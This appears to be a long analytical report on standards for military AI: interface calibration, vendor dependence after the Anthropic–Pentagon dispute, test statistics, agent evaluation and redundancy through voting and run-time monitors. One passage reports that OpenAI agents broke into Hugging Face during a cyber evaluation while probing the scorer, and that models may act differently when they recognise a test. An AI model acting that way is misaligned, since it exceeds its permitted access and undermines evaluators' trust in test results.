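Two messages can comply with the same interface even though their values mean different things. Suppose a camera and a radar each report a drone with a confidence of 0.8. The camera's vendor has checked its scores, and 80% of the objects that get 0.8 are drones. The radar's vendor passes on the raw output of its neural network, and only 55% of the objects with that score are drones.

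Assume also that half of all objects in the area are drones and that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A fusion program that treats both scores as accurate multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The radar's true odds are only about 1.2 to 1, so the correct result is about 4.9 to 1, or 83%. A gun set to fire at 90% would therefore fire when it should have waited.

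A standard could prevent this by defining the score as the fraction of detections with that score that are correct, and by requiring vendors to show that their scores meet this definition. The demonstration would hold only for the test conditions. The calculation above also depends on the models making independent mistakes, and whether models from different vendors do so is a separate question.

Two parts can also interpret every message the same way and still do the wrong thing. A command to attack a bus has the same format as a command to attack a missile launcher, and flight software that keeps the aircraft safe will carry out either. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the Air Force's CCA experiments, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that systems built to A-GRA are not all equally good.

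### Supplier redundancy and the dispute with Anthropic

A common interface makes it easier to change suppliers, but it does not by itself provide supplier redundancy, which means having a second vendor able to take over if the first withdraws, fails or is excluded. The second vendor needs a contract, and its system needs permission to run on the network in question and should already have passed tests for the job.

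In 2026 the Pentagon lost a supplier of frontier models. It had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025 (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026).

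Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on certain surveillance and warfare uses. In February it questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran, and publicly objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current models weren't reliable enough to run. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and its chief technology officer said it was not democratic for a company to limit military use.

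The administration cancelled all of Anthropic's federal contracts on the grounds that the company was a "supply chain risk". The label comes from laws meant to keep out suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on a system. Anthropic challenged the decision in two parallel lawsuits. In March a judge granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. In June Freedberg described the legal battle as ongoing, and on 8 October Vincent wrote that the dispute continued.

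Each side has a reasonable point about reliability. A commander can't plan a campaign around a vendor that might object halfway through. A vendor often knows better than the buyer where its model fails, and no shared technical standard yet defines the operational envelope of a frontier model. Without such a standard, the contract terms partly defined that envelope. A standard could settle whether a model is reliable enough for a given weapon, but not whether a government should carry out mass surveillance, because that objection would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

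In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Several of these eight companies are more likely to depend on one another than to replace one another, because Oracle mainly sells databases and computing, and Amazon and Microsoft host other companies' models as well as their own.

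President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, orders agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to limit how the government uses its AI. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that this came from the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum is also meant to streamline procurement, and it allows tightly limited waivers for pressing needs.

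The threat of termination works only if the government can manage without the vendor, and the waivers suggest that it sometimes can't. The National Security Agency reportedly still uses Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, under such a waiver. The rule also removes suppliers, and if several companies refuse the same use, the government has to end its contracts with all of them at about the same time. Having contracts with several companies then gives it little protection.

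### How replaceable a frontier model is

Connecting a different model is easy because most vendors' models accept and return text over a network, but getting the same work out of it is harder. Staff refine their prompts, the written instructions to a model, to suit the model they already use. They also adjust software tools to the way that model calls them, and often build their tests around its mistakes. A-GRA can specify what a command to turn means, but nobody has a comparable specification of what a model must do when a prompt asks for a cautious summary of twelve intelligence reports.

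Small differences in accuracy compound when a model works through many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. If the old model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks. A replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time completes only about 74%. The replacement might score worse here despite being the better model overall, because the staff wrote every prompt for the old one.

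The limited evidence from the Anthropic case is mixed. The Pentagon began switching to other companies' models early in 2026, and in March its technology chief said he was fairly confident about working without Anthropic. But the ongoing dispute gave him a reason to say so, and the agency's continued use of Mythos suggests that some jobs had no good substitute. How much performance the Pentagon lost in the switch isn't publicly known.

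Armed forces can reduce the problem by owning their prompts, tool connections and test cases, and by running a second vendor's model on the same tests every few months. Suppose keeping a second model ready costs $20 million a year, and each month without a working model costs $30 million. If an unprepared switch takes six months and a prepared one takes one, preparation saves $150 million when the vendor is lost. The second model is then worth its cost if the yearly chance of losing the vendor is above 20/150, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon broke with one of its four frontier vendors within about a year of signing with them. Advance warning would also help, and a Senate bill introduced in October would require large AI contractors to report incidents that threaten a model's availability.

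### Whether a fixed architecture ages too fast

The slow pace of standard-setting is also the main objection to adopting a fixed architecture. STANAG 4586 seems to support this objection, since its current edition appeared in 2017, two months before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But an old interface isn't necessarily obsolete. The commands a drone needs from its control station may have changed little since then, even if the software that sends them has changed a lot.

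The objection is more serious when technical progress makes the dividing line a mistake. A-GRA separates the software that flies the aircraft from the software that fights with it. A single future neural network might do both jobs better, for instance by using the aircraft's exact handling to dodge a missile. The architecture would either forbid that design or make it pass every decision through an interface that wasn't built for it. Vendors could get around this by adding private messages, but an aircraft that depended on them would again be tied to one company.

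NATO can at least revise an architecture in parts. Its standard for the electronics of land vehicles, STANAG 4754, has eight volumes. According to the catalogue, NATO issued new editions of four of them in February 2023, including those on data and safety, kept the 2018 editions of three, and added a volume on weapons and similar equipment in October 2024. The US Air Force can revise A-GRA faster because it doesn't need other governments to ratify the changes. An ally that adopted A-GRA would get those changes just as quickly but would have no vote on them.

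A technology's age matters most for frontier models, whose uses are changing too quickly for anyone to know which divisions between components will last. For these models, states could reasonably start by standardizing the format of tool calls and activity logs, and wait before standardizing anything deeper. The case for a fuller architecture is stronger for aircraft and sensors, which stay in service for decades and will outlast several generations of their software.

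## What a common test requirement would have to specify

The invented clause for a vehicle detector, with its 90% pass mark and 3,000 labelled frames, is precise enough to put in a contract, but a vendor could meet it with a poor detector, for instance by taking all the frames from a few clear videos. A common test requirement has to rule out such loopholes, using wording that testers in several countries would apply the same way.

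The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the department's own test teams. It mostly concerns narrow trained models, describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy, and sets no pass marks or required number of trials. Its starting point is that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers of ordinary equipment can measure performance at a few points and estimate it between them, but no theory justifies doing that with a neural network.

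### The operational envelope

An aircraft's envelope might consist of ranges of altitude and speed and a list of permissible weather. Performance within it mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can predict the exceptions from physics, such as abrupt changes near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a trained model can fail at scattered points well inside its envelope after tiny changes in the input. A requirement therefore has to specify both the limits of the envelope and how testers sample conditions within it.

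Suppose the envelope covers four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night, which makes 24 combinations. A test with 288 images, split evenly, has twelve for each combination. Even if the detector gets all twelve right, its true failure rate there could be as high as 22%. The detector could therefore score well on average and still fail one time in five in snow at night.

The clause should also set a separate minimum number of frames for rare but important cases. If one frame in a thousand shows an ambulance, a realistic set of 3,000 frames will contain about three, far too few to show whether the detector mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles. The guidebook likewise says that a statistically representative sample may be counterproductive for such cases. The clause should define "fog" as a visibility in metres, so that two countries don't run different tests under the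 same name.

### Measures and pass marks

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is often a bad measure. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which ten are missile launchers. A detector that never reports anything classifies 9,990 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A useful detector might find nine of the ten launchers and wrongly flag 1% of the other objects, or about 100. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the first detector's.

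Two other measures in the Department of Defense guidebook are more informative. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, which is 90% here. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is nine out of about 109, or 8%. But if launchers made up half the test set, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. A common requirement that sets a minimum precision must therefore also fix the proportion of targets in the test set. It could instead set a minimum recall and a maximum false-alarm rate, which don't depend on that proportion.

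Setting a target for only missed detections or only false alarms can make the other worse. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose maker is rewarded for catching attacks. Training then makes the detector raise the alarm too readily, perhaps so often that troops can't use it.

An average can also hide a single very large error. A model that estimates the range to a target could be 1 metre out on 999 shots and 2 kilometres out on the thousandth, for an average error of about 3 metres. The guidebook calls for testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. Developers can train a model to limit its worst errors, but this usually reduces its average performance, so the buyer has to decide how much average performance to give up for smaller worst-case errors.

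Requiring a system to match the crew it replaces, instead of meeting a numerical threshold, can work if the clause names the crew, its training and the conditions, and if the crew takes the same test. The guidebook discourages requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" because they don't specify whether the system must match the best human or an average one, or whether that human is having a good day or a bad one.

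Someone still has to decide how much failure is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI laboratories and AI safety organisations have taken over this decision. They say these groups have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones, which lowers safety standards and so speeds up military adoption. They want foundation models to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to defence and safety-critical systems.

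Vendors shouldn't choose the thresholds their systems must meet, but carrying over the old thresholds is difficult. In civil aviation, for example, engineers must show that a catastrophic failure is unlikely to happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate through test flights.

### How many trials

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes 299 trials, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The required number is roughly 3/p, so showing a rate below one failure per billion flight hours would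 take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

A test that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. A system that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has just a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Allowing one or two failures but requiring more trials gives the buyer the same confidence and makes good systems more likely to pass.

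| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The requirement would also have to limit the number of attempts. A detector that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If its vendor can take the test ten times with fresh images and report the best result, the chance rises to about 40%.

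Frames from one video aren't independent trials, because a detector that misses a tank in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the 3,000 frames come from 30 clips of 100 frames each, and the correlation between results within a clip is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%. The clause should count separate encounters with vehicles instead of frames.

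Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, particularly for safety-critical functions. But simulated results may not hold in the real world. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a model may react to details of a simulation that people and ordinary software ignore, so a simulator that the Pentagon has accredited for testing conventional weapons needs checking again before anyone tests AI in it. A requirement could set a minimum number of live trials and reject the simulated results if they disagree with the live ones.

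Mathematical proof is another possible substitute for trials. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

### Attack by a simulated enemy

The arithmetic above assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the envelope, but an enemy looks for cases where the system fails. To imitate this, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends adversarial tests in which the result of each attempt guides the next, so that testers can find failures that lie between the test points of an ordinary plan.

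Testers can't add the results of the two kinds of test together. Random trials estimate how often a system fails. A failed attack shows only that a particular team, with particular means, did not find a weakness in the time it had, so the requirement has to specify the team's size, means and time. To use invented numbers, it might allow four people five days and 10,000 queries to the model, with no access to its internal weights. It might also let them repaint or cover a vehicle, and count the attack as successful if the detector misses the vehicle throughout a drone's approach. A fixed list of attacks would be easier to repeat, but vendors could train their models against it.

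A common test requirement would also have to specify who is responsible for the test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how two offices could both miss an attack. Security testers look for known software vulnerabilities and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither tests whether a doctored image can make the robot move dangerously.

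### The people in the test

Most military AI works with a person, and that person's mistakes are part of the system's performance. Suppose a targeting aid makes 50 bad recommendations in every 1,000. Expert operators who catch 80% of them let 10 through, while a tired crew using the same software catches 40% and lets 30 through.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office has listed 13 human factors to test, including workload, trust and knowledge of the system's limits. The Department of Defense guidebook, which reproduces the list, advises testers to judge the quality of training by testing representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. It also calls for human monitoring that works even when operators are bored or tired. Operators' trust is well calibrated when they rely on a system neither more nor less than its performance warrants.

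These factors are difficult to turn into pass marks. The office found no ready-made measures for two of the thirteen: the effect of a system's explanations, and unexpected behaviour that emerges when people and machines interact. A common requirement could still specify who takes part, how long they have been on shift, how many decisions they face per hour, and how many bad recommendations they may accept. It should also set a minimum number of operators, because 300 decisions by three officers are weak evidence of how the rest of an army would perform.

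### Who runs the test

Developers normally hold back 10 to 30% of their data for testing. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests dividing this further, so that outside testers have a set the developers never use. Otherwise, a developer who adjusts the model after seeing the test results is in effect training on the test, even if no test image enters the training data.

Independent testing costs money, and the contract has to provide for it from the start. US procurement rules presume that the government will generally not pay for a vendor's data. The guidebook adds that standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and that clauses on "software" may not cover the trained model. A ministry that accepts these clauses may be able to test the whole vehicle but not to run the detector on its own images. A common requirement should therefore give the ministry the right to do both,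 and to inspect the training data for gaps. Vendors may refuse or charge more, since they often regard this data as their most valuable property.

### Updates and monitoring in service

Retraining a model changes its performance, and the Department of Defense guidebook says testers generally can't predict by how much. Strictly, then, the 299 trials are evidence only about the model before retraining. Repeating them takes minutes with stored images, but 75 days with live flights at four a day. The Pentagon wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release.

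It takes less work to run the old and new models on the same inputs and count the differences, because nobody has to label the right answers. If both models give the same decision on all of 598 random inputs, testers can be 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. If testers were also 95% confident that the old model's failure rate was below 1%, they can be at least 90% confident that the new one's is below 1.5%. This bound gets looser with every update, so the requirement should include a full retest after a fixed number of updates.

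This works only within the conditions already tested. Trials in a desert don't show how a system will perform in a jungle, where Browne and Bailey expect a model trained mostly on desert images to struggle. The 22 practices that American, Chinese and other experts agreed on include a fresh hazard analysis before such a move. A requirement could specify which tests each change triggers. A new theatre would require trials there, a new display would require a test with operators, and new model weights would require the automated tests and some live ones.

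Performance can also decline without an update, for example because the enemy changes its vehicles or a camera lens gets dirty. The usual check for this "drift" compares the inputs a system now receives with those in its training and test data. The check may need recording equipment that no single mission requires and that the buyer has to order in advance. Kapusta and colleagues make approval depend on such upkeep, with revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

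Counting failures in the field is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose a unit uses a system 100 times a month and the system fails 1% of the time. Three or more failures will occur by chance alone in about one month in twelve, so one such month is weak evidence that the failure rate has tripled. The unit may also never learn that it identified a target wrongly. Pooling failure reports from several armies would help if they recorded failures in the same form.

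### Learning assurance in aviation

Civil aviation faced the billion-hour problem long before AI, and its answer was to check how engineers build a system as well as how it performs. Developers of safety-critical flight software trace their code back to written requirements. Nobody can do that for the individual weights of a neural network. Learning assurance is the aviation industry's substitute, and it has roughly six steps:

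1. Engineers define the operational envelope and derive from it what data they need.
2. They collect and label the data, check that it covers the envelope, and split it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model and record the settings and data versions.
4. They test the trained model on unseen data, including slightly altered inputs.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, since the conversion can change its answers.
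6. Someone independent checks the data and the learning process.

Two committees, EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34, are responsible for the joint standard for this kind of work. The European Defence Agency listed it as unfinished in May 2025. The early aviation work concentrates on models that stop learning before they fly, so it wouldn't cover an aircraft whose model keeps learning in service.

Such a standard could fill a gap at the Pentagon. A Pentagon instruction requires programmes to verify and validate the models and data they use, and to accredit them for a specific purpose. Verification means checking, for example, whether the labels are right and whether anyone has tampered with the data, while validation means checking whether the data covers the mission. But when the Department of Defense guidebook appeared, the Pentagon had published no procedure for doing either with machine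 learning. Each service was to write its own, which could easily produce incompatible procedures.

Learning assurance should carry over well to military functions with close civil equivalents, such as landing or avoiding other aircraft. Target recognition is harder because the second step depends on gathering data that represents what the system will encounter. Runways are undisguised and photographs of them are plentiful, but an army may have few images of an enemy's newest vehicle and none of the camouflage the enemy will use in a war.

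### From test results to a decision

Officials who approve a system want a summary of this evidence. The Pentagon has long used technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7, with a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose that a system also pass five gates: alignment with its commanders' goals and limits, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

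The gates cover what the old scale misses, but they set no numerical thresholds. Browne and Bailey accept that deciding when a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement, and that the tolerable error rate depends on the use. One country could therefore pass a system that another fails. Readiness levels are useful for reporting test results to busy officials, but they are a poor substitute for the tests.

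An assurance case connects the evidence more closely. Kapusta and colleagues, who include staff of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. For the vehicle detector, the claim might be that it misses fewer than 1% of vehicles in the envelope, and the evidence would be 299 trials without a miss. The argument would be that testers drew the trials at random, that the trials were independent, and that the army is fielding the version they tested. A reader can then see which part of the case no longer holds after an update. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of risk-assessment method to the developer, which suits one department with many programmes. Allies would need to agree on more of the method to compare each other's cases.

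Shared software could make the tests more uniform. In March 2026 the Pentagon sought a common evaluation harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models and records the results consistently. To support a common test requirement, a harness would have to keep test sets hidden from vendors, log every attempt, not only the best one, record the exact model version, and rerun the tests after each update. It couldn't determine what the pass marks should be or show that the test images resemble conditions in the next war. Live trials and tests with operators would still have to be done separately.

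### Different uses, leaked tests and changing enemies

No single test suits a target detector, a maintenance model and a planning aid, but Bisconti and Galisai's split between a general standard and separate profiles allows for different tests. The general standard can cover the calculations for trials, the definitions of the measures, the independence of the testers and the triggers for retesting. The profiles should specify the operating envelope, the pass marks and the simulated enemy.

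Vendors will also learn to pass a shared test without building better systems. Suppose a detector finds 85% of vehicles in new images and all the vehicles in images it was trained on. If a third of the test images leak into its training data, it scores 90% and passes. Keeping the test images secret and replacing them regularly reduces this problem, but every ally that holds a copy could leak them. Allies could instead keep the images in one laboratory that runs the test for everyone, though they would have to trust the host.

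An enemy can change its equipment and tactics faster than a committee can change a test. That is a reason to give test results an expiry date and to test how quickly the vendor can correct a fault. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires the second. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a programme must show before fielding that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A common requirement could set a maximum number of days for such corrections.

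Frontier models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with logs from service, but neither step guarantees that a model will behave the same way in tests and in service.

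### Agents in command and control

A common test requirement is least ready for software agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options, and promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether such agents can be rigorously tested. It reviews 240 documented test practices and finds that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

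Some of the assumptions concern whether testers can specify what the system will do. An agent that takes eight steps and chooses among ten tools at each step can act in 100 million different sequences, not counting differences in what it enters into the tools. It may also pick its own sources of information, so testers don't fully control its inputs.

An agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. If testers clear the memory before each run, the trials are independent, but the agent isn't the one that a headquarters will be using in its fourth week. If they keep the memory, each trial affects the next, so the results can't be treated as independent. Testing copies of the agent saved after a day, a week and a month would help, but it would triple the cost.

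Agents can also fail in combination. Richard and colleagues note that two components' outputs can each be valid and still conflict. For example, two planning agents might send the same tanker aircraft to different places. The last group of assumptions concerns supervision. When agents delegate work to one another, events move faster and the operator has less time to step in, so the presence of a human doesn't show that anyone is in control.

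According to Richard and colleagues, testers can still state claims about an agent and collect evidence for them, but test results only weakly support conclusions about how it will behave in the field. They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods for doing so mature. Testers could confine the agent to a stated mission, judge its whole sequence of actions instead of only the final answer, and have software block forbidden actions while it runs. They could also measure how much the agent varies between runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will usually pass a single run, but it has only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

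Evidence about an agent also needs an expiry condition and a named person responsible for acting on it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a decision that an authority keeps making for as long as the agent is in service. As a hypothetical example, approval might lapse after 30 days, when the agent gains a tool, or when its memory exceeds a set size.

States could probably write a common test requirement now for an agent with a fixed list of tools and a memory that operators clear after each task. They have much less basis for approving an agent that can add tools or create further agents after certification, because the testers would not have tested the system that the commander ends up using.

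## Redundant systems and the reliability they add

Trials can show that an AI component fails less than 1% of the time, but armies can't run enough of them to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers reach very low failure rates through redundancy, combining parts so that a disaster happens only if several fail at once. The benefit depends on how often the parts fail together and, for many uses of AI, on whether a simpler system can take over.

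### Forms of redundancy

The simplest redundant system is a set of identical computers that vote. On an aircraft, for example, three computers run the same program on the same data, and the aircraft follows the answer that at least two of them give. This protects against a burnt-out chip, which usually affects one computer, but not against a neural network's mistakes, because three copies of one network normally give the same wrong answer to the same image.

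A system can also take a majority vote among detectors of different designs. An army might buy detectors from three vendors who trained them on different images, or have one detector use radar returns instead of video. The majority can then correct a mistake that only one detector makes. Engineers call this diversity, and it requires the army to pay for three development programmes.

A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that watches a complex one and switches control to a safe fallback when the complex one crosses a limit. The monitor doesn't do the AI's job and may only need to detect, for example, that an aircraft is about to hit a hill.

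An army can also keep a manual or older system ready, such as paper maps or last year's radar software. This backup helps only if someone notices that the new system has failed, switches over in time and remembers how to use the old one. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists the loss of human skills among the ways AI could raise nuclear risks. A gunner who never aims by hand would probably lose that skill too.

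A person with the authority and means to overrule the machine is also a form of redundancy. Governments promise this form more often than any other, and its reliability is the hardest to calculate.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three detectors each give a wrong answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. A two-out-of-three vote fails if two or more detectors are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three possible pairs, and all three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with the sum of these probabilities, 3p² − 2p³.

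If each detector is wrong with probability p = 0.01, the vote is wrong with probability 0.000298, about 34 times less often than one detector. The gain is much smaller for poor detectors. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, and if each is wrong more than 50% of the time, voting makes the result worse.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several redundant parts at once. For the detectors, that cause might be fog, a new camouflage pattern or a badly labelled set of images that all three vendors bought. Suppose 10% of each detector's failures come from a cause that affects all three. This shared failure has a probability of 0.001, and voting can't correct it. Each detector also fails independently with a probability of about 0.009, so the probability that independent failures make the vote wrong is about 0.00024. The total failure probability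 is about 0.00124, only 8 times lower than that of one detector.

| Share of each detector's failures that have a common cause | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement on one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000298 | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.00039 | 26 times |
| 10% | 0.00124 | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 2 times |

Adding detectors barely changes this. With a 10% share, even a hundred detectors would still have a 0.001 probability of failing together. An army with money for a fourth detector would usually do better to spend it on making the first three less alike.

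Because the detectors share a common cause of failure, testing each one separately does not establish how often the vote fails. If each detector completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can conclude that each fails less than 1% of the time. They can conclude from this that the vote fails less than 0.03% of the time only if the detectors fail independently. Showing directly that the detectors fail together less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 failure-free trials in which all three face the same scenes.

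The voting rule also determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer. Suppose each detector misses 5% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects, and the detectors' errors are again independent.

| When the system reports a vehicle | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone reports it | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two reports it | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two report it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
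| Two of three report it | 0.7% | 0.03% |

A minefield survey might accept a report from either of two detectors, because a missed mine can kill someone. A weapon that fires on its own would need at least two detectors to agree. A standard that required only "two redundant detectors" would allow either rule, although requiring agreement misses 39 times as many vehicles as accepting either report.

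### Why written assessments are hard to put to a vote

Voting works when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. The program can count votes for "vehicle" and "no vehicle", or take the middle of three altitude estimates. But three language models that each write a page on an enemy's intentions will produce three different pages, and someone or something has to judge whether any of them agree. If another model does this, its mistakes can undo the benefit of having three. An officer could do it instead, but would have to read all three pages.

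The models can fill in a form instead, but their majority votes can then be inconsistent. Suppose an attack is considered likely if and only if a brigade is moving to the border and carrying live ammunition. Model A reports both, model B reports only the movement, and model C reports only the ammunition. A vote on each piece of evidence finds both movement and ammunition, which implies that an attack is likely, but a vote on the conclusion finds that it is not, by two to one. A standard would have to specify whether the models vote on the evidence or on the conclusion. For most written work, it is more useful to treat disagreement as a signal that someone should check the sources than to settle it by a vote.

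### How a run-time monitor works

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design for a run-time monitor, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. For an autonomous vehicle, it works like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be a moment later if it carries out the command.
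3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that position.
4. If so, the vehicle carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while it still can.

Suppose a drone must not cross a border. It is flying towards the border at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. The monitor checks the drone's position every tenth of a second, in which time the drone covers 2 metres, and the position reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 57 metres from the border. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing how the neural network chooses its route.

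The US Air Force has used a similar design on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When waiting any longer would make escape impossible, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots.

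The record shows that a simple automatic fallback can work on a fighter in service, but not how well a monitor would contain an AI, because here the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted low flying. A monitor for an AI pilot needs similar limits on when it intervenes, or commanders will want it disabled in combat.

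ASTM International, a civil standards body, published F3269, a practice for such designs, in 2017. It first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The practice separates the complex function from the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, and covers how the system checks the monitor's input data. Engineers can use it to set limits on a function they can't fully verify, but the limits themselves depend on the aircraft and mission. A military standard could cite F3269 and add those limits in a profile for each use.

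Suppose a neural network gives a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor or its fallback fails once in 10,000 times it is needed. The drone then has an accident on one flight in 10 million. But this calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If the monitor and the network rely on the same satellite navigation signal and an enemy falsifies it, the drone may cross the border even though both are working as designed.

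### Functions without a simple fallback

A monitor needs a limit it can check and a safe fallback. Many of the functions armed forces most want from AI lack one or both.

A monitor would have to distinguish buses from missile launchers to check whether a detector has misclassified one as the other, and that is the same problem the detector has to solve. The monitor could enforce simpler limits, such as a permitted area, a maximum number of shots and a list of protected sites. Those limits would prevent some disasters but not an attack on a bus inside the permitted area. The Air Force's split between flight and mission software has the same gap, because flight software can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground without identifying what the aircraft is attacking.

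Holding fire is often a safe fallback for a drone that hunts vehicles. For a ship's air defences, neither holding fire nor firing is safe, because an approaching object may be a missile seconds from impact or an airliner. A drone that loses its radio link may also have no good option if flying home would take it over a neutral country.

Planning and intelligence software has no physical limits for a monitor to check. A monitor can stop a software agent from sending orders or deleting files, but it can't detect whether the agent's summary left out an important report. For these functions, redundancy has to come from other sources of information and from people.

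### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

Nuclear warning is a hard case because either kind of mistake could be catastrophic. A country that ignores a real attack may lose its missiles and leaders, and one that believes a false alarm may start a nuclear war.

The United States requires two different physical effects to indicate an attack, a rule it calls dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how satellites first detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars then track the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a heat sensor but not a radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which would not have registered on a satellite as burning rocket motors.

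The requirement resembles the rule that both detectors must report a vehicle, so it makes false alarms rare but causes more misses and delay. Radars may detect intercontinental missiles only several minutes after satellites do, and these missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines can arrive sooner.

The United States accepts that cost because there are so many false signals. US senators Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers called another 147 to assess possible threats to North America, and only four incidents reached the next level, a threat assessment conference.

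### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, software for simulating a Soviet attack got into the live display of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning system. The same attack appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. An officer comparing screens could have taken the match for confirmation, but every screen showed data from the same source.

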